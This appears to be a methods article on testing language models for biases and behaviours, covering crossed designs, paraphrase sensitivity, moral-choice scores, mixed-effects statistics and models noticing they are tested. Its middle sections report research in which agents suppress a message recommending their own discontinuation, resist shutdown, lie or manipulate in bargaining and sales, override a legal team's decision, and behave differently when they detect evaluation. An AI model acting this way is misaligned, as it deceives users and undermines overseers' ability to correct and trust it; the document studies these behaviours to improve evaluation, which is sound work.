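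Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came close to crossing many structures with two stories. They had models play repeated two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs, first as abstract games and then, with prompts adapted from Lorè and Heydari, as a chief executive's financial decisions. They kept the payoffs and the history of moves the same and tested how well the models could infer the other player's strategy, judging by both what the models reported and what could be read from their internal activity.

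The main findings held in both versions. For example, the model's internal activity usually contained a more accurate estimate than the one the model reported. But the smaller models did much worse at inferring the other player's strategy in the business version, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. A tester who compared only the largest model's results would have missed this. The retold games tested the models' estimates but not their moves, so they don't show whether the moves would also have stayed the same.

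The same study used a small crossed design to find out why the models were much more likely to make the best move when it was labelled A than when it was labelled B. Since A also came first in the list, the models might have favoured either the letter or the position. Sobotka and colleagues then listed B first, and the models still favoured A. In a game where "cooperate" is always option A, a preference like this would look like a cooperative attitude, so testers should vary the labels as well.

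### Moral choices that should and should not change

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, applied a crossed design to moral choices by AI agents. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three situations. In the first, a smart-home company's support agent talks to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of the cost. The agent has instructions to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit their needs, and must decide whether to recommend the sale. The other two situations involve a chemical leak that the agent could stop without the required approval, and a customer who asks a financial company what it does with personal data.

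Each situation came in five paraphrases and at five levels of escalation. The paraphrases kept the facts and numbers the same, so they should not have affected the choice. The escalation levels changed one morally relevant fact. In the smart-home case, the price of the upgrade rose from a negligible fee to half of the customer's monthly pension, so the agent should have become less willing to recommend it, or at least no more willing. Each model faced each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

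To measure the response to escalation, Libert and colleagues averaged the paraphrases and compared the net change from the lowest level to the highest with the total movement along the way. Leaving out a correction for chance, the score is

$$M = \frac{|p_5 - p_1|}{|p_2 - p_1| + |p_3 - p_2| + |p_4 - p_3| + |p_5 - p_4|}$$

where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the rates of choosing the action at the five levels. Suppose an agent recommends the upgrade in 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and then 40% of runs. The net change is 50 points and the total movement is 110, so the score is 0.45. An agent whose rate falls from 90% to 40% without ever rising scores 1.

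Most models responded to escalation in an orderly way, and only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and situation scored below 0.9. In the smart-home case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 was less orderly, recommending the sale less and less often up to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth.

The paraphrases had far more influence than they should have. For eight of the nine models, the rates for different paraphrases were more than 50 points apart in at least one combination of situation and level. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the worst result among 15 combinations, so it doesn't describe the model's usual behaviour. But a gap that large is a reason to ask independent readers whether all five paraphrases describe the same case.

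A large gap at one level can come from a fairly consistent policy. An agent might always recommend the upgrade below some price and never above it. If one paraphrase makes the agent stop recommending it at the third level and another at the fourth, the rates at the third level will be 0% and 100%, although the paraphrases give identical results at the other four levels. An agent that responds at random to each paraphrase could have the same largest gap, so a reader needs more than that number to tell the two agents apart, and the complete grid of results can provide it.

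An agent has to pass both tests, because the easiest way to pass the first is to never change the answer. An agent that always recommends the upgrade gives the same answer to every paraphrase, but it would also recommend an upgrade that took half of a pensioner's income. It would still get full marks for its response to escalation, since the scoring penalises reversals but doesn't require any change. In the smart-home case, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large had almost the same rates at every price.

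Libert and colleagues detect such agents with a third condition, in which everyone involved agrees on what should happen. For instance, the person responsible for the customer requests the upgrade, or the company rules out such sales to vulnerable people. An agent that always makes the same choice is right in only half of these versions and scores 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 in the data-policy case, meaning it was right about 72% of the time. It favored openness so strongly that it sometimes insisted on giving details after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors.

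A constant answer can be correct. In the chemical case, several models went along with an engineer's request to intervene whatever the level of escalation, but they also acted correctly when further information settled the matter. Llama 3.3 had a perfect overall score there. But success in one case did little to predict success in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical case and 0.21 in the data-policy case. With only three cases, the study can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

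Other recent models have passed both kinds of test in a different setting. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two options in clinical cases. Rewording the phrases that expressed a value changed fewer than 9% of choices on average, not clearly more than the 3% that changed when the models saw the same text again. Reversing the ethical meaning of the case changed many more. The rewording left the rest of each case unchanged, whereas Libert and colleagues rewrote the whole situation, which may explain part of the contrast.

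### What drives an agent's behaviour

Testing every combination of factors soon requires many runs, because each new factor multiplies the number of combinations. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) crossed five models with ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of personas. With ten repetitions of each combination, this made 10,000 games of ten rounds each. The software checked that every combination was present and that the recorded payoffs matched the intended scale before releasing any results.

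When there are more factors, a tester can draw combinations at random. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute to study what leads agents to act against people's intentions. They built 11 environments that give an agent a chance to engage in such "unsanctioned behaviour". In one, an assistant decides which messages a chief executive should see, and a message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The unsanctioned behaviour is to suppress that message.

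The researchers varied 12 features of these environments. Six were strategic, meaning they affect whether the behaviour would serve the agent's goals. These include a threat to replace the agent, a conflict between its goal and people's goals, and whether the action would work. The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. An environment that supports every value of every feature has about 7.4 million combinations, too many to test in full, so each run used a randomly chosen value for each feature. The study collected 628,653 runs across 23 models.

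As in a bias test, the evidence comes from comparing runs with and without a feature. Suppose a model often interferes with its own shutdown in a carefully written scenario. It may be trying to preserve itself, or the scenario may contain phrases that could lead it to do almost anything. If the model interferes just as often when nothing threatens it, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated all the effects together with a logistic regression:

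$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

*P* is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, *b* is a baseline for each model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds. When stories or games have different baselines, the size of an interaction can therefore depend on the scale. If a story raises one rate from 2% to 4% and another from 33% to 50%, the interaction is 15 percentage points but almost zero in log odds. A tester should say which scale an interaction refers to.

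Giving the agent a goal and creating a conflict with people's goals had some of the largest effects. When these two features had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the action would work made little difference, which suggests the agents reacted more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their choices. But the text usually said only briefly whether the action would work, while goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs, so some agents may have overlooked this detail.

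An effect in the expected direction can still have an explanation other than bias. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a decision to buy computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that this may be reasonable, since a stronger disagreement gives the assistant more reason to check.

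The regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it doesn't estimate interactions between features. It would have described GPT-4 poorly in the game experiment, where the effect of the payoffs almost disappeared among friends. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the regression separately for each model and environment. Comparing those fits can show that a feature matters in one environment and not in another, but not how two features combine.

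The main driver of a behaviour can differ between environments. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, crossed five instructions, ranging from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, with three levels of incentive and three of difficulty. They tested six models in six environments, with 13,590 runs in total. When agents bargained over tokens, the penalty for lying mattered most. When they sold a product, its quality mattered most, because an honest description of a defective product would lose the sale. The penalty had almost no effect on Llama, the only model in the group without reasoning training, although the largest penalty made lying plainly unprofitable.

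A model that manipulated more than the others in one environment did not reliably do so in the next. Across pairs of the first five environments, the average correlation between the models' manipulation rankings was 0.055. Six models are too few to make any single correlation reliable. Each environment also had its own measure of manipulation and its own version of "difficulty", so some of the disagreement between rankings may come from the measures rather than the models.

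### Scenarios tuned until the behaviour appears

Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified their environments to produce some. Such tuning can lead to a false explanation. Suppose a tester believes that threats cause agents to suppress messages, and writes a scenario with a threat. The agent suppresses nothing, so the tester keeps rewriting the scenario until it does. The tester then removes the threat, sees less suppression, and concludes that the threat was the cause. But the tester had selected the text because it produced suppression with the threat in place, and almost any later change could have reduced the behaviour.

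Chance alone can produce this result. Suppose an agent suppresses the message in 2% of runs, with or without a threat. The tester tries 20 drafts that contain the threat, with 50 runs each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one draft will show three or more suppressions, a rate of at least 6%. If the tester reruns that draft without the threat, the rate will probably fall to around 2%, and the threat will seem to have tripled it. New runs of both versions would expose this error, but they would not help if the chosen draft contained a phrase that has an effect only when combined with the threat.

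Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly sampled configurations, which varied in whether they included a threat and in their other features. They aimed for changes that raised the average rate of the behaviour across all configurations, so the tuning did not favour those in which they expected it. They also chose the models at random, since an environment tuned on one model could make that model look worse than the rest.

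This makes it safer to compare the effects of different features, but the environments still come from a search for bad behaviour. Bad behaviour is likely to be more common in them than in ordinary use, and even the effects of the features may not carry over to ordinary use.

Testers of cognitive biases face the same temptation when a scenario shows no shift. If they rewrite a framing problem until the gain and loss wordings produce different answers, they have selected for the result they meant to test. They have a good reason to rewrite a problem if nearly every answer is the sure option, because a rate near 100% leaves little room for a shift. They can judge each rewrite by the average rate over both wordings, several stories and several models, and wait until the text is final to compare the two wordings.

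## Testing whether the model recognises a famous experiment

Textbooks, articles and websites describe famous experiments together with their results, so a model may repeat the expected answer, or avoid it because its training data explained the trick. Either way, a textbook scenario is a weak test of how the model makes ordinary decisions.

Disguising the famous text can't show on its own whether a model recognised the original, because the disguise can also remove the cause of the bias. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models made this error less often when meaningless codes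 replaced the words that trigger it. The codes made the problem harder to recognise, but they also hid the stereotype that leads to the wrong answer.

### Naming the experiment and inventing its content

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that separately varies whether the prompt names the experiment and whether it uses the original content. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine work. The content is either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as one in which a logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak. The prompt also includes a sentence describing an agreeable personality, a sentence describing a disagreeable one, or neither. This gives 12 combinations per experiment and 41,904 trials across the seven experiments.

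Four of the experiments allow a direct comparison with people. In the conformity test, which the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, five scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answers. The invented version uses strings of symbols. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without an added personality. On the anchoring index, 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the answer follows it completely.

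| | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: answers that follow the group | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | 37% |
| Anchoring: median index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing: shift in the sure option | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | 50 points |
| Sunk cost: shift in continuing | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 35 points |

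When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model never followed the group on this easy task. With 120 trials per combination, that is compatible with a true rate of at most about 3%, which rules out any sizeable tendency to conform. When the prompt named the experiment, the model often stated the correct answer and then changed it to agree with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines in those trials. Two Llama models followed the group in fewer than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

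One of those Llama models shows clearer signs of recalling the original experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly", Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97% and 86%, so its behaviour depended much less on the famous material. This comparison is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes misjudged the symbols even without a group, while gpt-oss-120B almost never did.

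The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, but it was larger in the invented version (79 points) than in the disease problem (62 points). The model was therefore not simply repeating the published percentages for the disease problem. It may still have learned the general rule that people gamble more under loss wording, and applied it to any story that the prompt called a framing experiment. Each version used a single scenario, so the difference in size is weak evidence about invented content in general.

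Without the name, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, and a preference that strong could hide a moderate framing bias. The disagreeable personality provides a partial check because it lowered the rate to about 50%, where a shift could show. The shift was only 4 points in the textbook version, and in the invented version it was 14 points in the opposite direction to the one a framing bias predicts. These results may be specific to the model or the stories, since GPT-4.1 showed a large framing gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment.

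No combination produced a sunk-cost shift larger than 2 points, so naming an experiment is not always enough to make this model reproduce the textbook result. But the text left little doubt about the answer, because it said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The result does not show how the model would handle a balanced choice, such as the one in the sunk-cost test described earlier.

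In the fifth experiment, the model divided points between its own group and another, and it often refused. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14% to 24% for groups named after a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19% to 10% for invented groups assigned by a coin flip. With either personality, refusals never exceeded 5%. The remaining answers to the named versions showed some favouritism, but comparing their averages is risky because refusals filtered the samples differently. Bose's program at first counted the refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

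The last two experiments failed as tests. In one, a peer did or didn't do the model a favour before asking for something costly. With or without the favour, the model complied every time when given an agreeable personality and almost never when given a disagreeable one, so these trials measured the effect of the sentence assigning the personality. The other experiment asked the model to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it. Its estimates were 4 to 19 points too low because the "others" were repeated answers from the same model and mostly agreed. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and the model probably did the opposite because of this unusual population.

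### When the anchor is the only information

The near-total anchoring on invented quantities may be a reasonable response rather than a bias. Suppose a researcher asks the model whether an invented country exports more or less than 4,000 tonnes of an invented mineral, and then asks for an estimate. The model has no data on the country, so 4,000 is the only hint available. Bose gives this explanation and bias equal weight. Anchoring was zero on known facts, which rules out a pull toward every number in the prompt.

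A standard formula shows how much weight a hint deserves. Suppose a reader's own estimate is *x*, with a typical error of *s*, and the anchor *a* comes from a source with a typical error of *r*. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best combined estimate is

$$x + w\,(a - x), \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + r^2}$$

Here *w* is the share of the distance toward the anchor that the reader should move. A reader who knows the answer has an *s* of zero and should ignore the anchor, while one who knows nothing has a huge *s* and should move almost all the way, if the source carries some information. These are the two results gpt-oss-120B gave. A random number carries no information, so the reader should give it no weight, however little they know.

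Bose proposes, but has not yet run, a test that could decide between the two explanations by giving the model different amounts of knowledge. The tester could state the exact quantity in one version of the question, a narrow range in another, a wide range in a third, and nothing in the last. If the model relied more on the anchor when it knew less, that alone would not settle the question, because a bias might grow in the same way. The tester should therefore also vary the anchor's stated source.

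Suppose the information in the prompt supports an estimate of 2,500 tonnes with a typical error of 500, and the anchor is 4,000.

| Stated source of the anchor | Reasonable weight | Reasonable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A report with a typical error of 500 | 0.5 | 3,250 |
| A report with a typical error of 1,000 | 0.2 | 2,800 |
| A random number generator | 0 | 2,500 |

An answer of 3,250 would be sensible after the first report but clearly biased after the random number. Many existing tests give an anchor without stating its source, so the tester has to guess how much weight a reasonable reader would give it.

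Jhang tested whether an anchor's stated source changes its effect on answers to factual questions. The prompt attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random number generator or to a "reliable reference source", and the high anchor was about 2.25 times the low one. After random anchors, gpt-oss-120B had an average index of 0.04, so its estimates were typically only about 3% higher after the high number than after the low one. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an index of 0.95, so its estimates roughly doubled. Not knowing the answer can't justify that, because the prompt described the numbers as random. gpt-oss-120B still needs to be tested on an invented quantity with a random anchor.

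*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports anchoring in most of the models it tested, often at least as strong as in people, but milder in larger models and those trained to reason. Differences in knowledge may partly explain this too. Larger models usually know more facts, so they may need a hint less without being any better at resisting an irrelevant one. The anchor in the budget test from Malberg and colleagues may also have seemed informative. The figure of 87% came from a random number generator, but the prompt didn't say so, and a manager with no other figures might take it as a sign of what the organisation expects.

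### When a name works as an instruction

In PsyAgentBench, naming an experiment may suggest how to respond as well as help the model recognise it. Even a reader who has never heard of Asch can take the phrase "conformity experiment" as a request to conform. The personality sentences can also suggest a response, since "comfortable disagreeing with others" comes close to telling the model what to do in a test of conformity. The sentence describing a disagreeable personality also reversed the framing effect when the prompt named the experiment.

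The instruction explanation fits the framing result less well. The model saw only one wording at a time, and the word "framing" doesn't indicate which option to choose. The model probably had to use some knowledge of how people answer to shift 62 points in the human direction. The term "sunk cost" indicates an answer more clearly, but it had no effect.

Bose suggests telling the model the wrong name for the experiment, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring experiment. If the model still follows the group, just mentioning a psychology experiment may be enough to make it conform. If it doesn't, either the word "conformity" or recognition of Asch's experiment could explain why it conformed under the correct name. A tester could then call the task "Asch's line study", which identifies the experiment without stating its result. If the model conforms under that name, that would be evidence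 that it recognises the experiment rather than treating the word "conformity" as an instruction.

Versions that don't name the experiment also need checking, because a model may still recognise it. For example, a scenario in which five people all make the same obvious mistake can still suggest a conformity experiment, even if they are judging invented symbols. The tester can show the model the scenario in a separate conversation and ask whether it resembles a known study.

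### Models that notice a test

A model may also realise that it is being tested without knowing which test it is in. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The tests included some for social bias and discrimination. The models gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested did best. These figures probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

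It is less clear whether noticing a test changes the answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. They may try harder to pass, or comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's statements about being in a test had little effect on its behaviour. This finding does not cover models that notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

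If a model recognises a bias test and becomes equally cautious in the control and the treatment, the effect of that caution may cancel out. The result is more distorted if the model suppresses the bias whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a model's answers shift by 20 points when it treats a scenario as a real request and not at all when it recognises a test. If it recognises eight of ten scenarios as tests, the average shift is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 8 points across scenarios. The tester would report a small bias that depends on the scenario, although the model has a substantial bias in every scenario it treats as real.

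The bias trigger can itself reveal that the scenario is a test. For example, a pointless question about 87% of a budget appears only in the treatment, so the model may recognise a test in that version but not in the control.

### Making scenarios more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to make tests harder for a model to notice. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment for the model being tested. The new version adds a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The developers also revised the scenario instructions by hand. They added concrete background and more varied names and places, removed phrases suggesting that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and introduced them later.

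Some cues in a scenario come from the task, and others come from the surroundings. A scenario about misuse of secret information has to contain secret information, but it doesn't need an implausible user or a tool that gives inconsistent answers. In a bias test, the trigger is part of the task and has to stay, but most of the story around it can change.

On Claude models, the revised instructions and the classifier together reduced signs of awareness by a median of 47.3%. The revised instructions alone reduced them by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These figures cover only cases in which a model said it might be in a test, and the developers had revised the scenarios with that measure in mind, so unspoken awareness may have fallen less.

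Most kinds of bad behaviour remained about as common as before. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had missed the subtler opportunities. The drop therefore probably doesn't mean that realism made the models better behaved. The same could happen in a bias test if the tester buries an anchoring number in a long email and the model overlooks it. Checking in a separate conversation that the model can find the number would help.

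Even realistic conversations can look like tests to a model. Among 13 benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, Petri's transcripts looked the least like tests on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still classified them as tests in over 90% of judgements, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 62%.

### Different stories, same telltale signs

Using hundreds of stories does little to prevent a model from recognising a test if the stories all look artificial in the same way. Every anchoring test from Malberg and colleagues asks a manager to choose a percentage, and every treatment first asks an odd question about one particular percentage. A model that has learned this pattern can recognise it whether the story is set in a bank, a hospital or a chemical plant. If it then gives the answer the test seems to call for, its answers will shift across all the stories, which will look like a genuine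 bias. It could also recognise the test and avoid the shift every time, in which case it will appear to be generally free of the bias.

A scenario's format may be a stronger cue that it is a test than its story. Researchers often look for awareness of being tested with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such probes mostly respond to the structured format of benchmarks and fail to generalise to free-form prompts, so they may be detecting multiple-choice layouts rather than awareness. The finding also shows how easily a whole set of scenarios can share a feature unrelated to its subject matter.

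Adding realistic detail may not help if the task makes no sense. In tests of misbehaviour by AI agents, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. A detailed description of a hospital won't explain why its manager must choose a budget share without seeing any costs. A better scenario gives the manager a reason to decide and the figures a real manager would have.

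To find out whether signs of a test shared across scenarios drive a result, the tester can present each scenario as a multiple-choice item and as an ordinary message, each with and without the bias trigger, while keeping the decision structure the same. If the shift appears in every story but only in the multiple-choice format, adding more multiple-choice stories will not show whether it occurs in ordinary requests. The tester can also ask the model, in separate conversations, which scenarios look like tests, using several questions because the answer depends on the wording. For tasks from one coding benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the conversation as a test when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind it, but nearly always did when they asked where it came from.

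## Estimating the bias across scenarios

To make a claim about a model's general behaviour, a tester has to treat both the scenarios and the answers to each one as samples. Psychologists learned this from experiments with words.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter tests a large group of people on some nouns and some verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another experimenter uses different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both differences are real, because in each experiment one list happened to be slightly easier than the other, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general.

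Clark discussed a thought experiment of this kind in 1973, crediting an earlier paper by Coleman, and called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In statistics, a fixed effect stays the same across the population of interest, while a random effect varies. The two experimenters treated the difference between their lists as fixed, although it would have varied with other lists.

Testing more people makes the problem worse. In *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, Frossard and Renaud (2020) imagine many laboratories that each choose some pictures of landscapes and houses and time how quickly people spot the landscapes. Each laboratory also compares pictures whose files have an even number of bytes with those whose files have an odd number. This difference can't matter to anyone looking at the pictures, but in any given set, one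 group will happen to be a little easier to recognise. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory will find a significant effect, half in favour of even numbers and half in favour of odd. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in 2012 that the rate of such false positives can approach 100% as the number of participants grows. Language researchers had changed their methods long before then in response to Clark's paper, but most of psychology had been slower.

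In a test of a language model, repeated runs take the place of participants. Runs cost so little that a tester can collect enough of them to make the effect of any quirk in a scenario statistically significant.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, demonstrated the fallacy with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They asked it how many times a word such as "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, and generated 500 new lists for each version of the task. These are the shares of correct answers for some of the versions.

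| List length | Original task | Reworded question | Different words in the list | "Mango" more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

For the original task with 20 items, the usual margin of error is about 4 points either way, but it only reflects which lists the program happened to generate. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy by 28 points, and replacing the fruit with airedales and aspidistras lowered it by 19. The margin was therefore far too narrow for an estimate of how well GPT-4 could count. It would also have been hard to guess which changes mattered. Replacing the fruit made no clear difference in lists of ten, and making "mango" more common hurt accuracy with 20 items but helped with 30.

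### A model with two sources of variation

A mixed model avoids the fallacy by allowing the effect to differ between scenarios. The data are *paired trials*, in which the language model answers the control once and the treatment once. In a framing test, a paired trial counts as 1 if the model takes the sure option only under gain wording, −1 if it does so only under loss wording, and 0 if it makes the same choice under both. For trial *i* in scenario *j*, the result is

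$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + e_{ij}$$

- μ (mu) is the average effect over all the scenarios that the claim covers.
- *u*ⱼ is the amount by which the effect in scenario *j* differs from that average. Its standard deviation is τ, the between-scenario spread.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is residual noise, the part of a single result that comes from run-to-run variation. Its standard deviation is σ (sigma).

The scenario effect *d*ⱼ is the average effect μ plus the scenario's deviation from it, *u*ⱼ. If μ is 0.20 and a wildfire story has a *u* of 0.15, its effect is 0.35, or 35 percentage points. No single trial can come out as 0.35, so a result of 1 has a residual of 0.65 and a result of 0 has one of −0.35.

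Some mixed models let only the baseline vary between scenarios. In a framing test, such a model allows for stories that make the language model more cautious under both wordings, but it still makes the assumption behind the fallacy, that the loss wording has the same effect in every story. Such simplifications can change a study's conclusion. According to Frossard and Renaud, Fisher and colleagues retracted a 2015 study of make-up preferences and hormone levels solely because they had let too little vary in their model. Paired differences avoid part of this problem because each scenario's baseline cancels out.

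With *S* scenarios and *n* paired trials in each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S\,n}$$

More trials of any kind reduce the contribution of noise, but only more scenarios reduce the contribution of τ.

Suppose τ is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and the tester can afford 500 paired trials. (For a choice between two options, σ can be at most about 0.71. A value near 0.5 fits a model that takes the sure option 95% of the time in one version and 75% in the other.) With five scenarios of 100 trials each, the standard error is

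$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{5} + \frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.092$$

With 100 scenarios of five trials each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{100} + \frac{0.25}{500}} = 0.030$$

The same number of trials gives an estimate about three times as precise. The table adds three other ways to divide them.

| Scenarios | Paired trials in each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.092 |
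| 20 | 25 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.024 |

Extra runs can't rescue the five-scenario design. Even with unlimited trials, its standard error would stay at 0.089.

A tester who pools the 500 results from five scenarios and treats them as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.024 instead of 0.092. If the true average effect is zero, the tester will still find a significant bias about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 trials per scenario, the false-positive rate rises to about 87%.

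The correct analysis supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose the five scenarios show an average effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.092. Because the tester has only five scenarios to estimate the spread from, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.06 to 0.46, and the test can't rule out an average of zero. With 100 scenarios and the same average, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26.

The design with 500 scenarios has the smallest standard error, but with one paired trial per scenario the tester can't tell how much of the variation is noise and how much is τ. A few repeats solve this. New scenarios also cost more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. If preparing a scenario costs as much as *c* paired trials, a fixed budget gives the most precise average when

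$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

With the values above, that means ten trials per scenario if a scenario costs as much as 16 trials (*c* = 16), and 25 if it costs as much as 100.

### Why the average may not predict the next case

The simplest way to measure the spread is to calculate each scenario's average shift and take the standard deviation of these averages. The result will be too large because each average still contains noise. With five paired trials per scenario, the expected variance of the averages is

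$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09$$

so their standard deviation is about 0.30, half as large again as the true τ of 0.20. The tester has to estimate the noise from the repeats within each scenario and subtract it. Standard software for mixed models does this automatically.

Five scenarios are too few to measure τ well, however many trials each one gets. If the estimate were 0.20, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.59. With 100 scenarios of five trials each, it would run from about 0.14 to 0.27.

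The spread matters most to someone who wants to know how the model will behave in a new scenario. If scenario effects roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

$$0.20 \pm 1.96 \times 0.2 \approx -0.2 \text{ to } 0.6$$

In a new scenario, the loss wording might therefore shift the answer by 60 points, have no effect, or shift it by 20 points the other way. The effect would be negative in about one scenario in six. Testing more scenarios would not narrow this range much. With 10,000 scenarios, the tester would know that the average effect lies between 0.194 and 0.206, but the effect in a new scenario could still be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. To make better predictions, the tester would have to find out what distinguishes the scenarios with large effects.

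The formula assumes that scenario effects follow a bell curve, but they may not. Model B from the constructed example at the start had effects of 80 points in two scenarios and none in the other six. The formula would give it a range from about −49 to 89 points, although no scenario had a negative effect or one between 0 and 80. A graph of all the scenario effects would show this pattern.

A mixed model also gives a better estimate for each individual scenario. With 100 scenarios and few runs in each, the largest observed effects will usually be partly luck. The model therefore pulls each observed effect toward the average, keeping only a fraction of the distance:

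$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{0.04}{0.09} \approx 0.44$$

If a scenario shows a shift of 0.80 over five paired trials, the best estimate of its true effect is 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.60, or about 0.47. The tester should run the scenario again before publishing it as a striking example.

### The gain from covering more conditions

How much breadth helps in practice depends on the real spread across scenarios. Gan and colleagues could measure this spread for questions about stereotypes because they already had answers to every combination of statement and template. Their target was each model's share of stereotyped answers, averaged over 360 templates. The templates covered 18 conditions, such as a particular role for the model or a particular tone. They then simulated smaller tests with 200 answers per model, 10,000 times for each of three designs, and checked how close each test came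 to the target.

The narrow design used a single template for all 200 statements. The random design used 200 combinations of statement and template drawn from the whole collection. The stratified design covered all 18 conditions, with one template and 11 or 12 statements for each.

| | One template | Random coverage | Stratified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in a model's score | 10.63 points | 1.86 points | 1.75 points |
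| Pairs of models in the wrong order | 20.6% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Mean difference between two repeats of the test | 14.36 points | 2.63 points | 2.48 points |

Testing with one template put about six of the 28 pairs of models in the wrong order on average. If two teams each chose one template at random, their scores for the same model would typically differ by 14 points. Spreading the same number of answers over the whole collection of templates removed most of that error, whether the spread was random or stratified. The stratified design gave slightly more accurate scores, and the random design ranked the models slightly better.

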